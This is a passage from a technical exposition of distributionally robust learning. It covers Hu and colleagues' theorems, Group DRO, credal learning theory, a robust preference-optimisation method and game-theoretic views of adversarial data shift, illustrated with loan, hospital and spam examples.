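with $\eta$ set so that the weights average to 1. Take a batch with losses 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0. If $\lambda=0.4$, then $\eta=0$ and the weights are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 2.5. If $\lambda=0.2$, then $\eta=0.25$ and the weights are 0, 0, 0.25 and 3.75, so the two easiest cases drop out and the hardest almost determines the step.

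The objective is a minimum over $\eta$, and each batch gets its own best $\eta$, so the batch objective is on average no higher than the objective on all the data, and usually lower. Small batches therefore bias the estimate of the worst case downward. *Large-Scale Methods* bounds this bias.

### Reweighting single loans

So far the lender has reweighted whole groups. Most work on divergence balls lets every case have its own weight, and with the zero-one loss this changes the outcome. If a model has error rate $p$, its loss on a single loan is 0 or 1, with standard deviation $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The worst-case risk at chi-square radius $r$ is therefore

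$$p+\sqrt{r\,p(1-p)}.$$

| What the ball can reweight, at radius 0.04 | Model 1 | Model 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (ordinary risk) | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Whole groups | 0.272 | 0.25 |
| Single loans | 0.314 | 0.337 |

Model 2 loses its advantage because the ball now contains distributions that put more weight on its mistakes, whichever group they are in. Its worst case leaves the three groups' shares unchanged but raises its error rate in each from 25% to 33.7%. This is a conditional shift specific to Model 2. Model 1's worst case is a different shift that puts more weight on Model 1's mistakes. Model 1 made fewer mistakes before the reweighting and still has the lower worst-case error rate.

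Ranking any models by worst-case risk gives the same order as ranking them by ordinary error rate. This is because the expression above depends on the model only through $p$ and increases with $p$ until the worst-case risk reaches 1, at $p=1/(1+r)$.

### Hu and colleagues' three theorems

*Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2018) proves three theorems about how the method behaves in classification. It keeps the radius fixed as the sample grows, to protect against a real change in the population. The work on variance regularisation shrinks the radius as data accumulate, so it protects only against an unlucky sample.

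Theorem 1 assumes the zero-one loss and any f-divergence ball of positive radius. A model whose worst-case risk is below 1 has a lower worst-case risk than another model exactly when it has a lower ordinary risk. If a model's worst-case risk is 1, so is that of every model with an equal or higher ordinary risk. Both results also hold for risks computed on a sample. The proof shows that the worst case can give all mistakes one common weight and all correct predictions another. If some mistakes had larger weights than others, averaging them would leave the risk unchanged and, by convexity, would not increase the divergence. The worst-case risk therefore depends only on the proportion of mistakes. In practice, tuning a model by its worst-case error rate will select the same settings as tuning it by its ordinary error rate.

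The theorem depends on all mistakes being equally bad. Suppose a missed default costs 1 and a lost customer costs 0.2. One model's only mistakes are missed defaults on 5% of applicants, while another's only mistakes are wrongly turning away 30%. Their average costs are 0.05 and 0.06. At chi-square radius 0.04, their worst-case costs are about 0.094 and 0.078, so the ranking reverses even though every applicant has a separate weight.

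Theorem 2 concerns surrogate losses. Learners minimise a smooth surrogate, such as the logistic loss, in place of the error count, which is hard to minimise because it changes in jumps. A surrogate is classification-calibrated if minimising it over all functions gives the Bayes classifier, which predicts the more probable label for every input. Hu and colleagues assume that the surrogate is classification-calibrated and symmetric between the labels, that $f$ is differentiable, that the training distribution is known exactly, and that the learner can choose any measurable function. Every solution of the DRO problem then makes the same predictions as the Bayes classifier for the *training* distribution, except perhaps on inputs that have zero weight in the worst case. At least one solution matches it on those inputs too.

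To see why, suppose 30% of a group of files default and the robust model predicts default for all of them. That could be optimal only if defaulters had more total weight than repayers, so each defaulter would need more than twice the weight of a repayer. But a model that predicts default has larger losses on repayers. Shifting some weight from defaulters to repayers would raise the average loss without increasing the divergence, since the weights would become more even, so the original weights were not the worst ones.

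This result is less damaging under covariate shift. The more probable label for each file stays the same, so the Bayes classifier is still the best choice for a learner that can use any function. Under conditional shift, the result is a serious limitation. If the default rate for these files rises to 60%, the best prediction changes to default, but the method would not have predicted default at any radius.

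Theorem 3 covers finite samples and limited models, including neural networks, as long as the model has a single numerical output and the loss is differentiable. It shows that any stationary point of the DRO problem (where the gradient or a subgradient is zero) is also a stationary point of ERM with a "steeper" loss, one that penalizes large errors more heavily. The worst-case weights never decrease as the loss increases, so one can absorb them into the loss function. For example, the logistic loss is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the margin, the model's score in favour of the correct label. A KL ball with $\lambda=1$ multiplies each gradient by a constant times $e^{\ell}=1+e^{-m}$, which gives the gradient of the exponential loss $e^{-m}$ up to that constant, so DRO with the logistic loss reduces to ERM with the exponential loss.

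Under a mild condition, which always holds for the KL divergence, a steeper version of a convex calibrated surrogate is also convex and calibrated. Hu and colleagues conclude that DRO still aims at the best classifier for the training distribution but becomes more sensitive to outliers. They draw a different conclusion from the same theorem for regression. Because the loss used in training is also the one that matters in use, a steeper loss can provide real robustness if the data contain no outliers.

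The conclusion for classification goes somewhat further than Theorem 3. Two calibrated losses lead to the same classifier when the learner can use any function and has unlimited data. But a linear model that cannot fit every group will do badly on at least one of them, and a steeper loss can change which one. The theorem gives no reason to expect the resulting classifier to be more robust, but it also doesn't show that it will be close to the one from ordinary ERM.

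### Reweighting groups instead of cases

All three proofs rely on the freedom to weight each case separately, so Hu and colleagues proposed restricting that freedom. The user divides the training data into categories, such as labels, subtypes of a label, or the times and places of collection. All cases in a category get the same weight, on the assumption that only the categories' shares will change. For a chi-square ball of moderate radius, the worst-case risk is the ordinary risk plus $\sqrt r$ times the standard deviation of the risk across categories. Model 1's risk of 0.272 came from this calculation.

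The categories have to be fairly coarse. If every loan had its own category, the method would reduce to the one it is meant to replace.

Hu and colleagues compared the methods on eight data sets, using linear classifiers and a KL radius of 0.5. Each cell below gives two percentages, the ordinary error rate and then the worst-case error rate when the categories' shares change within that radius.

| Data set and categories | ERM | DRO on single cases | DRO on categories |
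| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blood, by label | 22.4 / 62.3 | 26.7 / 53.5 | 33.4 / 36.7 |
| Adult, by label | 15.3 / 30.4 | 15.4 / 30.4 | 18.7 / 19.1 |
| Satimage, by label | 25.2 / 39.5 | 30.8 / 47.9 | 32.2 / 39.6 |
| Letter, by subtype | 17.5 / 52.1 | 28.0 / 60.1 | 34.2 / 43.0 |

Reweighting categories gave a lower worst-case error than ERM in eleven of the twelve comparisons, though usually a higher ordinary error. Reweighting single cases did worse than ERM in nine of the twelve, even on worst-case error. Optimisation had not failed, because DRO on single cases did achieve the lowest worst-case value over its own ball when Hu and colleagues measured performance with the training loss instead of the error rate.

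The test used the same categories and radius as the training, so it shows what a user gains by guessing the kind of shift correctly. None of the comparisons used a real-world shift.

Later work has confirmed Theorem 1. *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie--Read Divergences* (2026), which covers a family of f-divergences that includes chi-square, treats the theorem as settling the optimisation problem, since under the zero-one loss any model that minimises the training error also minimises the worst-case training error. The remaining question is how much data the learner needs, because the worst-case risk can magnify small estimation errors. At chi-square radius 0.04, a model with no errors has a worst-case risk of zero, but one with an error rate of 0.0001 has a worst-case risk of 0.0021. Around Model 1's error rate of 0.23, an estimation error grows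 by only about 13%.

The theorem's conclusion also holds for the 2025 alternative with an acceptable risk $\tau$. With the zero-one loss on single cases, $\mathbb{E}_P[e^{\ell/k}]$ depends only on the error rate, so models with fewer errors again rank higher.

### When the model can fit every case

Categories do not help if the model is flexible enough to fit all the training data, because every category then has zero training loss and the weights have nothing left to emphasise. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) developed this idea into a theory in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, a year after they proposed DORO. They use "generalised reweighting" for any method that repeatedly assigns a weight to each training case, which may change between steps, and then takes a step to reduce the weighted loss. This includes ERM, importance weighting, most forms of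 DRO and Group DRO.

The simplest result is for linear regression with squared loss and more parameters than training cases. Each gradient step adds some multiple of each training input to the parameters, and the weights affect only the multiples. Suppose there are two cases, with inputs (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) and labels 1 and 0, and training starts from zero. Training can then reach only linear combinations of the two inputs, and the only combination that fits both labels is (2/3, −1/3, 1/3). The parameters (1, 0, 0) also fit both labels, but training can't reach them under any choice of weights. In general, if the inputs are linearly independent and the training error goes to zero, the final model depends on the inputs, the labels and the starting point, but not on the weights.

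Zhai and colleagues illustrated this with six images of handwritten digits, five of a 0 and one of a 1. ERM, importance weighting and Group DRO converged to the same parameters, although the last two gave extra weight to the image of the 1.

They then extended the result to very wide, fully connected neural networks, which behave almost like linear models during training. The extension requires a small learning rate and example weights that converge to positive values. As the width grows, the difference between the reweighted and ERM networks' predictions shrinks to zero. Penalizing distance from the starting parameters changes this only if the penalty is strong enough to stop the network from fitting the data. If the training error still falls below $\varepsilon$, the predictions differ by at most order $\sqrt\varepsilon$.

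Classification works differently because no finite parameters minimize the logistic loss, so the parameters keep growing. For linear models, Zhai and colleagues show that the direction of the parameters approaches that of the max-margin classifier, which keeps the nearest training case as far as possible from the decision boundary. The weights on the training cases again don't affect this limit. For wide networks, the proof needs a penalty that keeps the parameters finite, and the conclusion covers only inputs that the max-margin classifier classifies with enough confidence.

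### How far this argument reaches

The theory does not apply to the lender's choice between Models 1 and 2, because neither fits every loan. It also assumes that training continues until the weights no longer matter. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that early stopping has helped reweighting methods beat ERM on some easy tasks, but they cite two large benchmark studies from 2021 in which the methods brought no significant improvement on realistic data, even with early stopping. They also acknowledge the objection that results about very wide networks may not carry over to ordinary ones, because very wide networks hardly depart from their linear approximation during training.

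Recent experiments are consistent with these limits. In Chen and colleagues' 2026 test on toxic comments, group DRO produced a large gain with a simple word-count classifier. That classifier probably could not fit every training comment, so reweighting could still change the fitted model. In the WhyShift study, robust methods did not beat ordinary ones, but this is only weak evidence for Zhai and colleagues' explanation, because the conditional shift there could make reweighting fail whether or not the model fits every case.

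Zhai and colleagues suggest three ways around the problem. One is to collect more data or start from a pretrained model, because the training cases and the starting point do affect the result. Another is to rescale the model's scores to require larger margins for small groups. The third is to keep the weights and change the loss. For large margins the logistic loss is close to $e^{-m}$, so tripling it is equivalent to reducing the margin by $\ln 3$, or about 1.1, which becomes negligible as margins grow. But tripling a loss that falls like $1/m^{\alpha}$ is equivalent to dividing the margin by $3^{1/\alpha}$, which still matters at large margins.

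## Sets built from several known environments

Using a divergence ball requires choosing a radius, and a single set of old loans gives little guidance on how much next year's applicants will differ from last year's. If a bank lends in four regions, its data can help by showing how much applicants vary between regions. Data from several hospitals can similarly show how patients vary, and data from several annotators can show how labels vary. The ambiguity set can then consist of the observed distributions and their mixtures, with no radius to choose.

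### Group DRO

Hu and colleagues reweighted whole categories of cases within a fixed radius. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, used a version without a radius, Group DRO, to train large neural networks. The user divides the training data into $m$ known groups with distributions $P_1,\dots,P_m$, and the set contains every mixture of them. Since mixing never raises a model's highest risk, the worst mixture is the worst single group, and the problem becomes

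$$\min_h\;\max_{g}\;R_{P_g}(h).$$

In the loan example, Model 1's worst-case risk is 0.8, its error rate in the third group, and Model 2's is 0.25, so group DRO selects Model 2. It would also select a model with an error rate of 0.79 in every group over Model 1, because the set includes a year in which all applicants come from the third group. Under the lender's limits on the groups' shares, Model 1's worst-case risk was only 0.30. Group DRO therefore makes most sense when each group matters in its own right or could make up most of the deployment data.

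A set of this kind can include conditional shifts if the known groups already differ in how their members behave. Suppose that 30% of applicants with a certain file default in one region and 80% in another, and that 90% of the old loans with this file come from the first region. The pooled default rate is 35%, so ERM predicts repayment, which is wrong for 80% of these applicants in the second region. Predicting default is wrong for at most 70% in either region, so if this were the only kind of file, Group DRO would predict default. Hu and colleagues' second theorem implies that reweighting individual cases would never produce that change.

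The training algorithm keeps a weight on each group. At each step it draws a case from one of the groups, multiplies that group's weight by $e^{\eta\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the case's loss and $\eta$ a step size, and rescales the weights so they add to 1. It then takes a gradient step on the model, scaled by the group's weight. Suppose three groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8. With $\eta=1$, one update for each group changes the weights to about 0.24, 0.29 and 0.48. If the losses stayed the same, ten rounds would give the third group 99% of the weight. In practice the model improves on that group, its loss falls, and weight moves to whichever group is now worst. Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm, which picked the worst group at each step, was unstable in some settings. Their own algorithm takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

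### Regularisation and group labels

Sagawa and colleagues tested Group DRO on three data sets in which a misleading feature is usually correlated with the label. The groups are the combinations of label and misleading feature. In Waterbirds, which places photographed birds on new backgrounds, most waterbirds appear over water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and few of the blond people are men. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and contradictions often contain words like "never". The table gives test accuracy in the worst group.

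| Data set | ERM, full training | Group DRO, full training | ERM, stopped early | Group DRO, stopped early |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

With full training, ERM and Group DRO both fitted almost every training case, so Group DRO had little advantage, though it still did better on Waterbirds. Stopping early prevented this fit, so better accuracy in some groups meant worse accuracy in others. ERM then lost accuracy in the rare groups, while Group DRO lost one to three points of average accuracy. Penalizing large parameters 1,000 to 10,000 times more strongly than usual had a similar effect on the two image data sets.

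A model's accuracy on a small group's few training cases is also a poor guide to its accuracy on new cases from that group. In Waterbirds, with the strong penalty, training accuracy exceeded test accuracy by 15.4 points in the smallest group and by 1.0 in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's number of training cases and $C$ is a constant chosen by validation. This raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

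A simpler method is to give every group the same total weight throughout training. After tuning, its worst-group accuracy was close to Group DRO's on Waterbirds (88.0% against 91.4%) but lower than ERM's on MultiNLI (64.8% against 66.4%). If the loss is convex in the model's parameters, some fixed weighting leads to the Group DRO solution, but without convexity there may be no such weighting. Sagawa and colleagues construct an example with two data points in which the best achievable worst-case loss is 0.6, but every fixed weighting leads to a model with a worst-case loss of 1.

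Group DRO needs a group label for every training case, but not for the cases the model is used on after training. To group pictures by background, someone has to suspect before training that backgrounds matter, and then record the background of every picture. No extra labeling is needed when the labels already exist, as with the hospital that took a scan, but hospitals may not be the most important way to divide the data.

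### Credal learning theory

Group DRO builds its set directly from the groups. Credal learning theory, proposed by Caprio and colleagues, starts from several training sets and gives several ways to build a credal set from them. The simplest is to fit a distribution to each training set and take all mixtures of these distributions. The others try to account for distributions not yet observed.

Caprio and colleagues illustrate two of them with four training sets and three possible cases. The fitted distributions are (0.3, 0.1, 0.6), (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and (0.15, 0.7, 0.15).

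One method puts a contamination set around each distribution before taking mixtures. With contaminated shares of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.25, the probability of the second case can range from 0.08 to 0.82. The lower limit, $0.8\times0.1$, comes from the first distribution, and the upper limit, $0.9\times0.8+0.1$, comes from the third.

Another method takes the highest probability of each case under any of the four distributions, which gives 0.4, 0.8 and 0.6, and divides these values by the largest. The results, 0.5, 1 and 0.75, become upper limits, and the credal set contains every distribution that stays within them. This includes a distribution in which the second case is certain, although that case's probability was no higher than 0.8 in any training set.

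A third method sets the lower limit on each case's probability to its lowest nonzero frequency across the training sets. In the paper's example, the label "4" makes up a third of one training set and is absent from another. The lower limit for "4" is then one third, so the credal set excludes the second training set's distribution. Caprio and colleagues ignore the zeros because otherwise a case that appears in only one training set would get a lower limit of zero. But the rule is unsuitable for a user who thinks the second training set might resemble future data.

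### The diameter bound

The main use of the credal set is to bound the error of a model that learns from one of its members and then meets another. Let $P$ and $Q$ be any two distributions in the set, $\hat h$ the model that ERM fits to $n$ cases from $P$, and $h^*$ the best available model under $P$. With the zero-one loss, the following holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$R_Q(\hat h)\le R_P(h^*)+\epsilon+\eta.$$

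The statistical error $\epsilon$ shrinks as $n$ grows. The other term, $\eta$, is the set's diameter, the largest total variation distance between any two of its members. The proof adds one step to the classical result. A model's risk is the probability that it makes a mistake, and the probability of any event differs by at most $\eta$ between two members of the set.

The diameter is also the widest gap between the upper and lower probability of any event. In the example with three cases, the set of mixtures of the four fitted distributions has a diameter of 0.7, and contamination increases it to $0.82-0.08=0.74$. The set with upper limits of 0.5, 1 and 0.75 has a diameter of 1, since it contains both (0, 1, 0) and (0.25, 0, 0.75). The bound is useless for that set because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

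The bound, like Ben-David's theorem, adds the same penalty to every model, so even a small diameter doesn't help the lender choose one. A lender with labelled data from each environment can compute each model's highest risk directly and will learn much more from that than from the bound.

Caprio and colleagues also use the credal set to reduce $\epsilon$. The classical bound depends on the total number of candidate models. They replace that total with the number of models that do badly under at least one extreme member of the set (one that is not a mixture of others). The reduction was small in their simulations. With 100 candidates and ten cases, 86 models met this condition, and the bound fell from 0.760 to 0.745. With 100 cases, it fell from 0.0760 to 0.0756. These figures are for the easier situation in which some candidate makes no mistakes.

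### Does the deployment distribution lie inside the set?

All of these guarantees assume that the deployment distribution belongs to the set. Caprio and colleagues consider this assumption natural when the training sets come from similar tasks, but they leave guaranteeing that it holds to future work.

For plain mixtures, the assumption is strong because the probability of any event under a mixture lies between its lowest and highest probability in the known environments. If between 2% and 5% of patients at each of four hospitals have a certain condition, a fifth hospital where 6% have it is outside the set, whatever else the hospitals have in common. If any of the five hospitals was equally likely to be the new one, the chance that the new one has the highest or lowest rate, and so falls outside the set, is 2/5, ignoring ties. With $N$ known hospitals the chance is $2/(N+1)$, so reducing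 it to 5% takes 39 known hospitals, even for a single condition.

A new environment outside the set does no harm if the model's risk there stays within the range of its risks in the known environments. If the model was fixed before anyone looked at the data, the chance that the fifth hospital gives it the highest risk is only 1/5. The chance will usually be higher if the model was trained to do well at the first four.

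*Credal Two-Sample Tests of Epistemic Uncertainty* (Chau, Schrab and colleagues, 2024) presents a test of the assumption that a new environment is a mixture of the known ones, for use once data from the new environment arrive. This specification test splits each sample in two. It uses the first parts to find the mixture of known environments closest to the new environment, and the second parts to test whether the new sample could have come from that mixture. Both steps measure distance by the maximum mean discrepancy, which is the largest difference between a function's averages under two distributions, taken over a certain family of smooth functions.

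The estimated mixture is never exactly right, and an ordinary test would count this small error as evidence against the set. With a fixed split of the data between estimation and testing, such as half and half, the test therefore rejects true mixtures too often, and more data do not fix this. Chau and colleagues solve the problem by using a larger share of the data for estimation as the sample grows. In simulations with three environments, the corrected test's false alarm rate was close to the intended 5%. The test could also detect data from distributions with the same centres as the known ones but heavier tails.

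A rejection is evidence that the new environment lies outside the set, but a failure to reject may only mean that the sample is small. Without the new applicants' repayment records, a lender can test only the inputs, so the test could miss a conditional shift.

The distribution within a group can also change. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, rebuilt the benchmarks so that the smallest group differed between training and testing. In their version of CelebA, none of the blond men in the training set wore glasses and all of those in the test set did, so no mixture of the training groups contains a blond man with glasses. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 59.8%, compared with 89.3% on the original split. The two tests used different images, so some of the drop may be due to harder test pictures.

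The remedy is a two-level set. The groups' shares can take any values, as in Group DRO, and each group's own distribution can also move within a transport ball, so the set can include cases absent from the training data. During training, the algorithm shifts the network's internal representation of each image a short distance in the direction that increases the loss, keeping the label fixed. Group $g$ has radius $\epsilon/\sqrt{n_g}$, so the smallest groups have the largest radii.

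| Data set and change in the smallest group | Group DRO | Two-level set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CelebA, glasses added | 59.8% | 72.1% |
| Waterbirds, seabirds instead of waterfowl | 91.7% | 93.7% |
| Coloured digits, rotated by 90° | 65.9% | 71.8% |

These are worst-group accuracies over three runs. The gain on CelebA is large, but accuracy is still 18 points below the method's 90.4% on the original split. On the digits, Group DRO's results varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of 8.2 points) that the difference may be partly due to chance. The method also reintroduces a radius, $\epsilon$, which the user has to set.

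### Separating environments from labellers

A credal set's diameter doesn't show why its members differ. Two hospitals may have different patients, or their radiologists may read the same scan differently. Different patients call for adapting the model, while disagreement between radiologists calls for clearer labels. *Structured Credal Learning* (Venkatesh, Hüllermeier and colleagues, March 2026) separates these two causes. The user lists the plausible distributions of inputs, called environments, and the plausible rules for labelling an input, called labellers. Each pair of an environment and a labeller defines one joint distribution, and the structured credal set contains all mixtures of these. Three hospitals and four radiologists give twelve pairs, including radiologists paired with hospitals where they have never worked.

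Three numbers describe such a set:

- $\eta_X$ is the largest total variation distance between two environments.
- $\eta^*$ is the largest expected disagreement, which is the distance between two labellers' label probabilities, averaged over the inputs of one environment.
- $\bar\eta$ is the largest disagreement between two labellers on any single input.

The diameter theorem states that

$$\max\{\eta_X,\eta^*\}\;\le\;\text{diameter}\;\le\;\eta_X+\min\{\eta^*,\,(1-\eta_X)\,\bar\eta\}.$$

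The lower limit holds because the set contains pairs that differ only in the environment and pairs that differ only in the labeller. For the upper limit, take two environments with densities $p$ and $p'$ at distance $\eta_X$, and let $m(x)$ be the smaller of the two densities at input $x$. The total of $m$ is the overlap between the environments, $1-\eta_X$. If two labellers disagree by $d(x)$ at input $x$, then the two joint distributions have at least $m(x)(1-d(x))$ in common there, so their distance is at most

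$$1-\int m(x)\big(1-d(x)\big)\,dx=\eta_X+\int m(x)\,d(x)\,dx.$$

The last integral can't exceed the expected disagreement in either environment, because $m$ is never larger than $p$ or $p'$. It also can't exceed the overlap times the largest disagreement. Those are the two terms in the minimum. (Environments that are closer together give a lower limit by the same argument.)

Suppose the distance between environments is 0.2, the expected disagreement is 0.1 and the maximum disagreement is 0.3. The lower limit on the diameter is $\max\{0.2,0.1\}=0.2$. The upper limit is the distance plus the smaller of 0.1 and $(1-0.2)\times0.3=0.24$, which gives $0.2+0.1=0.3$. If the environments were 0.8 apart, their overlap would be 0.2 and the smaller term would be $0.2\times0.3=0.06$, so the upper limit would be $0.8+0.06=0.86$ instead of $0.8+0.1=0.9$.

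Two hospitals can produce exactly these figures. Suppose that two radiologists treat clear scans identically, but that one reports a tumour in 60% of ambiguous scans and the other in 30%. Ambiguous scans make up two fifteenths of the total at the first hospital and a third at the second, so the environments are 0.2 apart. The expected disagreement is 0.04 at the first hospital and 0.1 at the second. (The diameter of this set is 0.2, the lowest value that the theorem allows.)

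A developer who measured disagreement only at the first hospital would underestimate its effect at the second by a factor of 2.5, although neither radiologist has changed. Venkatesh and colleagues call this gating, meaning that the environment determines how much of the labellers' disagreement appears in the data. In a simulation, they moved a pair of environments across the range of inputs while keeping the distance between them at 0.38. The distance between the joint distributions rose sharply when the pair reached the region where the labellers disagreed. The size of a covariate shift is therefore a poor predictor of its effect if people disagree about how to label the inputs that become more common.

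### Measuring the diameter from disagreement

With a single environment, $\eta_X$ is zero and the diameter is exactly $\eta^*$. If each labeller always gives the same label to the same input, $\eta^*$ is simply the share of cases on which the two most discordant labellers differ. With $K$ labellers who all label the same $n$ cases, the estimate is within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln\big(K(K-1)/\delta\big)}{2n}}$$

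of the true value with probability at least $1-\delta$. For ten labellers and $\delta=0.05$, 375 cases are enough to bring this margin down to 0.1.

If individual annotators are inconsistent, their observed disagreement overstates the diameter. If two annotators each make random errors on 10% of yes-or-no questions, independently of each other, they disagree on $0.1+0.1-2\times0.1\times0.1=0.18$ of the questions. The paper gives this as the diameter, which is safe but too cautious, because the two annotators have identical label probabilities for every question and the diameter is therefore zero by the paper's own definition.

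Some of the loss from real disagreement is unavoidable. Suppose two consistent radiologists give different answers on 10% of scans, and nobody knows which of them will set the standard at deployment. Any answer a model gives on those scans will be wrong by at least one radiologist's standard. Choosing between their answers at random gives an expected error of 5% by either standard, and no model can guarantee less. Venkatesh and colleagues prove a general version of this result, in which the worst-case excess risk can be as high as $\eta^*/2$ however much data the learner has.

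To train a model on a structured credal set, the learner applies Group DRO with environment–labeller pairs as the groups. Venkatesh and colleagues describe this as free of hyperparameters. There is no radius to tune, but the user still decides which environments and labellers to list. Someone also has to supply labels for the pairs that never occurred, for instance by having one hospital's radiologists read another's scans. The published experiments check the bounds on simulated distributions, where the upper bound exceeded the true distance by 0.10 to 0.17 on average when both environment and labeller changed. They do not test whether the method produces more accurate models.

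### Three levels of shift in preference training

Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, bring group shares, inputs and labels together in a method for training language models on human preferences. It builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of them marked as better. For a prompt $x$ with preferred response $y^+$ and rejected response $y^-$, DPO computes the margin

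$$M=\beta\left(\ln\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\ln\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right),$$

where $\pi$ gives the probabilities of the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ those of a fixed reference model, and $\beta$ is a scaling constant. The loss is $\ln(1+e^{-M})$, so training raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones.

The ambiguity set has a separate radius for each of three levels of change: each group's share of the comparisons, the prompts within a group, and people's judgments of which response is better. If the radii for prompts and judgments are zero, the method reduces to Group DRO with a limit on how far the shares can move.

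The third level has a simple solution. Suppose that up to a share $\rho$ of the preferences for a given pair of responses could be reversed. Reversing one changes its loss from $\ln(1+e^{-M})$ to $\ln(1+e^{M})$, an increase of exactly $M$. The worst-case loss is therefore

$$\ln(1+e^{-M})+\rho\max(M,0).$$

The ordinary DPO loss always falls as the margin grows. With the extra term, the loss is lowest at a margin of $\ln\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$ for any $\rho$ between 0 and one half, or about 2.9 for $\rho=0.05$. At that margin, the model's implied probability that the preferred response is better is 95%, and training does not push it higher because the loss allows for 5% of preferences being reversed.

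At the prompt level, the algorithm perturbs each prompt's numerical representation in the direction that increases the loss, as Jo and colleagues did with pictures. At the group level, it updates the weights as in Group DRO.

Jian and Yang tested the method on comparisons built from a data set of emotional texts. They formed six groups by automatic clustering, not from environments identified beforehand. They then applied three shifts, which changed the groups' shares, replaced words in the prompts with synonyms, and changed the mix of two reward functions that determined the preferred response. The table shows accuracy for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, with no shift and with all three shifts at once. WDPO is an earlier method that puts one transport ball around all the preference data.

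| Method | Average, no shift | Worst group, no shift | Average, all shifts | Worst group, all shifts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 86.9% | 77.8% | 82.6% | 76.4% |
| WDPO | 84.9% | 84.1% | 84.2% | 78.8% |
| Group level only | 84.9% | 77.3% | 82.1% | 76.1% |
| Prompt level only | 85.9% | 83.8% | 84.4% | 79.7% |
| Preference level only | 85.6% | 78.3% | 83.2% | 76.1% |
| All three levels | 87.0% | 85.1% | 85.3% | 79.9% |

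The full method did best in every column, but most of the gain came from the prompt level, and the group level alone did slightly worse than DPO. The full method's advantage over DPO in the worst group was larger without any shift (7.3 points) than with all three (3.5). This suggests that much of the benefit comes from general regularisation, perhaps because perturbing the prompts makes it harder for the model to memorise its training data. The experiments with shifts used only this model and one with about a billion parameters, both far smaller than the leading models of 2026.

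The method also gave some protection against poisoned preferences. It did better than the competing methods at high rates of poisoning when an attacker reversed the pairs with the clearest preferences, but rDPO, which is designed for random label errors, did better when the reversals were random. On six general benchmarks, with models of up to 8 billion parameters, most scores changed by about a point or less. The main exception was IFEval, an instruction-following test, where the largest model improved from 75.4 to 79.6 at its best setting.

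## Adversaries who change the data

Hospitals differ from one another for reasons that have nothing to do with the model that reads their scans. Spammers, on the other hand, change their messages because a filter blocks them. An adversary like this differs from ordinary shift in three ways: it has a goal, it can concentrate on rare errors, and it can choose its move after seeing the model. (Someone who poisons the training data has to act before the model exists.)

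The goal determines which errors matter. A spammer wants spam to reach the inbox and gains nothing when the filter blocks a genuine message.

Rare errors matter because an adversary can repeat them. Suppose a model fails on one case in a billion. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) points out that a million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the problem. The failure would hardly matter in ordinary use, but an adversary who finds such a case can submit it until it makes up, for example, 1% of the traffic. The chi-square divergence between the old and new distributions is then about 100,000, so the new distribution lies outside any chi-square ball of reasonable radius, although a contamination set with $\varepsilon=0.01$ contains it.

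A very low error rate is weak protection against someone searching for errors. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) cites an experiment on an artificial high-dimensional data set in which an adversary could reliably find errors even when the model's test error was below $10^{-8}$.

### Why the order of moves matters

In 2004, Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues analysed spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary. In a toy version, an email provider has two filters but can run only one on each message, and a spammer can put the advertisement in text or in an image. The table shows the share of spam that gets through.

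| | Text spam | Image spam |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text filter | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Image filter | 0.5 | 0.2 |

If the provider chooses first and the spammer sees the choice, the text filter lets through 60% and the image filter 50%. The provider's best choice is the image filter. If the spammer has to commit first, the provider can pick the matching filter, and at most 20% gets through. In symbols,

$$\max_Q\min_h R_Q(h)=0.2\;\le\;0.5=\min_h\max_Q R_Q(h).$$

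The left side can never exceed the right, because moving second is never a disadvantage. The two can be equal, as in the lender's choice between Models 1 and 2, where both are 0.25. Model 2 and the mix (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) form a saddle point, meaning that neither the lender nor the adversary could do better by changing its choice alone.

The spam game has a saddle point only if the players can randomise. If the provider uses the text filter for a random 3/8 of messages and the image filter for the rest, 35% of spam gets through whichever kind the spammer sends. A spammer who sends equal amounts of both kinds also gets 35% through, whichever filter the provider uses. The order of moves then doesn't matter, as long as the second player sees only the first player's probabilities and not the outcome of each draw.

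More generally, the order of minimising and maximising can be exchanged if both sides choose from convex sets, at least one of the sets is compact, and the risk is continuous, convex in the learner's choice and linear in the distribution. Risk is always linear in the distribution, and credal sets are convex, so the conditions that fail are usually those on the learner. For example, the risk of a neural network is not convex in its parameters. Randomised classifiers help because tossing a coin to choose between two classifiers gives exactly the average of their risks.

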